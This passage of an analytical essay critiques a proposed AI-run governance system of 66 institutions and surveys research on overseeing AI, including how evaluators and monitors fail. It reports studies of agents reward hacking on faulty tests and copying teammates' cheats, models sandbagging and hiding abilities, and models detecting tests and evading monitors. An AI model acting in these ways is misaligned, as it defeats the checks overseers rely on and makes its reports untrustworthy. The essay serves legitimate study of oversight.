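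Ruan uses a theory from the sociologist Talcott Parsons to decide which institutions an economy of agents needs. Parsons held that every society must obtain resources, pursue goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into the same four, which gives 16 cells, and fills the cells with at least 66 institutions, each with a narrow job such as policing lending or archiving verdicts. Only about eight of the institutions appear in the worked example.

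People keep a few powers. A human board must approve constitutional amendments and any new institution with authority in more than one country.

Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation, which promotes the system, and the system would run on NetX's digital token. These ties are no reason to dismiss the design, but they make independent evidence more important. There is no independent evidence yet on capture, bootstrapping, mandate conflict or the accountability regress. Ruan reports no simulation results for any of the four and leaves that work to the last of three research phases.

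### Capture

Ruan's main defence against capture is to put each overseer in a different cell from the agents it oversees. Other institutions would then audit the overseer's decisions for an enforcement gap.

Ruan concedes that these auditors would get their own mandates from the constitution they are supposed to protect. For example, the registry of agent "citizens" could influence its own oversight by deciding who counts as a citizen, because citizens take part in overseeing it. Ruan wants constitutional limits that break this link but has not yet specified them.

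Separate cells also add little independence if they all run the same AI model, because one flaw or successful attack could then affect every institution.

The proposed funding is another reason for doubt. Ruan expects the companies that deploy agents to sponsor the institutions, with a subsidy because the sponsors would bear the cost while everyone benefits. Factories in Gujarat also paid for their own oversight, and the results were poor.

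### The first eight institutions

For bootstrapping, Ruan looks for the smallest set of institutions that would prevent a catastrophic failure. Ruan defines this as a state in which no agent's actions have any oversight, or in which nobody could detect capture. The preliminary answer, for a single company, is eight:

| Institution | Job |
|---|---|
| Constitutional engine | Checks that every act of governance fits the constitution |
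| Judicial body | Settles disputes and enforces sanctions |
| Citizenship registry | Records agents' identities and voting rights |
| Marketplace governor | Oversees how agents get tasks |
| Guardian watchdog | Monitors the software that can freeze an agent |
| Precedent registry | Archives verdicts for use in later cases |
| Treasury | Manages tokens and budgets |
| Compliance monitor | Checks that agents meet basic legal requirements |

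Ruan also requires the constitutional engine and the judicial body to exist before any institution that can impose sanctions, and the citizenship registry to exist before any vote.

Twelve more institutions start work when several companies join together. They include a financial regulator, a tax body, an office that admits and expels companies, and an auditor of agents' values. Four others allocate tasks, arbitrate over resources, verify commitments and reconcile the rules of different countries. The last four handle appeals, constitutional review, legal compliance and the freezing software across the whole group. The remaining institutions start work only when the system expands to long supply chains and an open global market.

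The ordering rules are sensible, but the founding procedure may be circular. Agents must normally vote before a new institution can start, and voting requires the citizenship registry. The registry is also an institution, so agents would have to vote on it before a list of voters existed. The founders could exempt the first eight institutions from the vote, but the system's authority would then rest on the founders. Ruan acknowledges that nobody has formally derived the order yet.

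The starting set also seems poorly protected against capture. Ruan singles out two institutions as structural defences, the guardian watchdog and an overseer of rating agencies, but only the watchdog is among the first twenty. If none of the first eight can detect capture in the others, the set fails Ruan's own test.

Ruan also sets targets for the most that the institutions should cost, as a share of the value of all transactions. The last column divides each target by the number of institutions:

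| Stage | Institutions | Target | Average per institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 8 | 5% | 0.63% |
| Several companies | 20 | 8% | 0.40% |
| Full system | 66 or more | 12% | 0.18% or less |

The targets assume that each institution becomes much cheaper, relative to trade, as the system grows. That could happen because a registry may cost little more to run for a million transactions than for a thousand. But if the average cost per institution stayed at 0.63 percent, 66 institutions would consume about 41 percent of the value of every transaction. Even at 12 percent, a trader with a 10 percent profit margin would lose money if paying the whole cost.

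### Conflicts inside and outside the system

Ruan would resolve mandate conflicts mostly by ranking constitutional provisions first, followed by framework laws, regulators' mandates and operating settings. When two mandates clash, a temporary rule decides which one prevails until the judicial body consults its precedents, reaches a verdict and adjusts a mandate. This could work well between institutions that all accept the same constitution.

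The constitutional engine would look for conflicts by comparing rules in pairs and tracing the effects through related rules. It could miss a three-way conflict like the one over where to store Tarnbrook's incident logs.

National laws are harder to reconcile. Ruan would design the institutions to satisfy as many countries' rules as possible and let companies choose a jurisdiction when a conflict remains. But a company can't escape the GDPR by choosing another country's law. If it can't comply with both laws, it would only be choosing which one to break. A verdict from AI jurors also would not bind a judge in New York.

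One of Ruan's examples is the conflict between the right to have personal data erased and the permanence of a blockchain. Ruan's own system keeps its records permanently on a blockchain, so it would create this conflict whenever those records contained personal data.

### A stop or a circle

On the accountability regress, Ruan claims "a constitutional answer in design but not a formal proof". Each institution has auditors, and the chain of auditors is supposed to end at the constitution. But Ruan names two different ends, the human board and the constitutional engine. The engine could override the board under conditions Ruan has yet to define, and the board must approve any change to the constitution that the engine applies.

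Whether the board and the engine really oversee each other depends on what happens when they disagree about their own powers. Suppose the board approves an amendment that removes the engine's power to override the board. The engine is the final overseer if it can reject the amendment; otherwise, the board is.

Human constitutions involve the same choice. India's Supreme Court held in 1973 that Parliament may not amend away the constitution's basic structure, which gives the court the final say on whether an amendment does so. In 2015 it used that principle to strike down an amendment on appointing judges.

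Ruan's design somewhat favours the engine over the board, because the amendment procedure would run as part of the engine's software. This would be troubling, since anyone able to alter the engine's code would outrank the board, whatever the constitution said.

Software like the engine can reliably check whether an amendment got enough votes, but not whether it is fair. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) formalizes this distinction mathematically. A system can guarantee that every action passes through a required checkpoint, but no general procedure can decide whether a policy is appropriate.

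Ruan also wants outside checks through public transparency, challenges by civil society groups and review by regulators. The chain of oversight may end with these checks, since a court could order the board or the foundation to act. If so, the AI-run institutions add more than sixty bodies lower in the chain without resolving who oversees those at the top.

A human board also has weaknesses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to supervise agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, and that an emergency switch may be useless after an irreversible action. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people who supervise automated systems lose the skills and familiarity they need in rare emergencies. A board could therefore approve hundreds of routine decisions and still be poorly prepared for a critical one. One suggested remedy is to ask reviewers,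 at high-stakes moments, what evidence would change their minds.

### Whether people can oversee what they can't follow

A more basic worry is that the board might not understand what it oversees. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government depend on the rarely stated assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds.

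Central banks show how this normally works. Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor with help from economists, and appoint somebody else. Even if the bank is secretive, they can still question and replace its leaders, so poor information does not prevent what Bovens calls debate and consequences.

Rost argues that this independence disappears when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers. Information, debate and consequences then weaken together, because all three depend on overseers being able to judge the system's performance for themselves.

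Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. Disclosure would help with COMPAS, whose reasoning is hidden, but would do much less for a system whose reasoning people can't understand. In comparing six governance arrangements, Rost also points out that some leading models detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, a problem that disclosure doesn't solve. Rost was the only person who rated the arrangements. The most capable AI systems in the sample were also under some of the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether AI capability or institutional weakness causes the strain.

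One objection is that Rost's argument is circular, because it applies tests from democratic theory to a system defined as beyond human understanding, which is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which they wouldn't if they were rigged. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that oversight always requires understanding. A person who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one, and a patient can compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive.

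Rost accepts that people can judge an AI system by its results when it is moderately more capable than they are, but warns that a far more capable system could shape the measures they use to judge it. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions whose results are disputed or slow to appear, such as sentencing policy, and weaker for settling payments, where people can check whether the accounts balance.

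Rost also assumes a single AI authority that is at least trying to do its job, and suggests that several systems checking each other might work better. Ruan's design has many such checks, so it depends heavily on whether one AI system can reliably judge whether another is trustworthy.

### A tower of AI supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, offers a proof that it can't, at least not with certainty. The argument has four steps:

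1. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, which would include safe behaviour.
2. The same limit applies to AI systems that rewrite themselves. No general method can tell in advance whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.
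3. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some of that system's behaviour. One strong enough to follow all of it is subject to the same limit.
4. Adding another supervisor repeats the problem one level up. A finite tower always has an uncertified top, and an endless one has no level at which certification becomes possible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) contains the related result that even an imaginary machine able to solve Turing's halting problem for ordinary programs could not solve it for machines like itself.

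The tower theorem rests on the strong assumptions that every supervisor can carry out any computation, has unlimited memory and rewrites its own code, and that some rewrites can make safe behaviour unsafe. It also requires the guarantee to be certain and permanent.

Engineers can avoid some of these conditions. Gumbau Mezquita argues plausibly that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it watches, but a powerful supervisor doesn't have to rewrite itself. If its developers freeze its code, it can't drift, and the tower theorem no longer applies to it. Rice's theorem would still prevent it from judging every possible system correctly. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that developers can also keep the tower theorem from applying by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, though this gives up some self-improvement.

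A time limit also makes AI systems easier to certify. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that no procedure can certify every system over an unlimited future, but adds that simulation can check a system over any fixed period. The system must always react to the same situation in the same way, and its environment must be known. AI agents on the internet seldom meet those conditions.

"Undecidable" also means only that no single method gives the right answer for every possible system, so a proof about one particular system may still be possible. In 2003, for example, French computer scientists proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though the search may take impossibly long.

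Most oversight requires only a high probability of being right, not certainty. Suppose an AI overseer wrongly approves one in a hundred flawed models. If testers give it 500 flawed models, chosen at random from the kind it will review, it has about a 0.7 percent chance of catching them all. A perfect score would therefore be strong evidence that an overseer's error rate on flawed models is below one in a hundred.

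As Gumbau Mezquita objects, a system can pass every test and still fail just outside the tested range, but the proof constructs such a system around tests fixed in advance. Testers can make such a system much harder to construct by choosing cases at random and keeping them secret. Even then, 500 tests reveal little about a disaster that happens once in a million cases.

The theorem rules out certainty about AI overseers, but we have never had that certainty about human overseers either. Nobody has a proof, for example, that the justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court will stay honest. The theorem matters most to anyone who, like Ruan, hopes to prove formally that the chain of oversight ends safely.

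### What an evaluator can't tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the premise that an evaluator can't grade a difference it can't perceive, and arrives at a regress without assuming that anything rewrites itself.

A judge that marked worked solutions by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9, would distinguish only ten kinds of solution. There are 20, because the reasoning behind each answer can be valid or flawed. A model that recognises flawed reasoning could therefore hide this ability from the judge by answering as if it lacked it. The judge could still detect a model that confuses 3 with 8, because the model would give the same answer where the judge expects two different ones.

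A pass therefore shows that the model can draw at least the distinctions the judge draws, but it doesn't rule out that the model can draw more. To find out what the judge is missing, someone needs a judge that can draw finer distinctions, and that judge has limits of its own. Mahran calls this "the regress of evaluators" and argues that it has no natural end, whether the evaluators are people or machines.

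The regress is most serious when an overseer has to show that a model cannot do something, such as help make a weapon. It matters less for Tarnbrook's loan tool, where the lender mainly needs to know that the tool can do its job.

Mahran's theory also implies that a second overseer is worth adding only if it can tell apart something that the existing ones confuse. If a second judge reads only the reasoning, the two together can distinguish all 20 kinds of solution, whereas asking the first judge again adds no new distinctions. Likewise, a log that the model can't write to is more useful than asking the model to explain itself again.

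Mahran cites a 2025 finding by Shashwat Goel and colleagues that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Several AI overseers built on similar models may therefore provide less of a check than the same number built on different models.

The theory simplifies real systems by assuming that a model either draws a distinction or doesn't, and that models remember nothing between tests. Mahran proves that a model could hide an ability, but not that any model will.

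### Cheating that spreads among agents

Overseers with different abilities can still influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this kind of influence, with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents wrote code and did not oversee anyone, so the results apply to AI overseers only by analogy.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. Most of the agents, including all those in this table, used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

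| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not stop the method from spreading, possibly because the record showed agents how to do it.

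In new teams with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, even though nobody had planted a cheat. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents working in teams without it.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted or rejected. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

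Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks warned that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30 percent. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unmarked cheat, but 82 percent cheated if the system had already accepted it. An audit note that reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 percent to 68 percent.

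These results give little reason to assume that AI overseers will make independent mistakes. Suppose five overseers would each approve a flawed model 7 percent of the time when working alone. If they decide independently, all five will approve it in about one in 600,000 cases. If they decide in turn, and each one after the first repeats a mistaken approval 94 percent of the time, all five will approve it in about one in 18 cases.

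Ruan's precedent registry could create the same conditions, because the judicial body would consult earlier verdicts before deciding a case. One bad verdict could then lead to many other bad ones. Ruan recognises that accumulated precedent may pull institutions away from their mandates, and plans to simulate this drift. Overseers could reduce the danger by recording their own decisions before they see anyone else's.

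The experiments also produced some encouraging results. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When a fresh agent took over a task with only written notes from an agent that had seen a cheat, 39 percent cheated, not much more than the 32 percent in the comparison group. But every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody knows how far these results apply to AI systems that judge other systems.

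### Testing AI overseers in bulk

Supporters of AI overseers can reply that nobody could run such experiments on human overseers. Vaid showed identical agents the same cheat hundreds of times, changing only its label. A regulator that wanted to know whether its inspectors copy one another's mistakes would have to wait years for enough cases, and the inspectors would remember the earlier ones.

Low cost also makes existing remedies more practical. Bob needed a large bonus to look for the shortfalls Ann planted, but an AI overseer needs none. Testers can give copies of the overseer thousands of planted flaws and erase the copies' memory after each one. A human inspector tested with one planted flaw a week would need almost ten years to complete 500 tests.

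Testers can alter an AI overseer to check whether it is hiding abilities. Mahran discusses experiments in which Cameron Tice and colleagues told models to underperform, then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying skill.

This reply is strong, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The systems under oversight can also adapt. In a 2025 study by Chloe Li and colleagues, which Mahran also discusses, a monitor approved 2 to 6 percent of successful attempts to underperform when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16 to 36 percent when they did.

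Testing overseers one at a time would also have missed most of what Vaid found, because the same model misbehaved only when it worked with others. Testers need to examine overseers in groups, give them access to the records they would see at work, and repeat the tests after every update. A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid notes that a different 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

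Even cheap tests of AI overseers help only if someone runs them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight an organisation could carry out from the oversight it achieves, because it may skip checks through negligence or to save money. Someone outside the AI-run institutions would have to choose the tests, keep them secret and be able to switch off an overseer that failed them.

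The NetX Foundation could begin by building the first eight of the 66 institutions, letting outside researchers plant a few bad verdicts in the precedent registry, and counting how many later decisions follow them.
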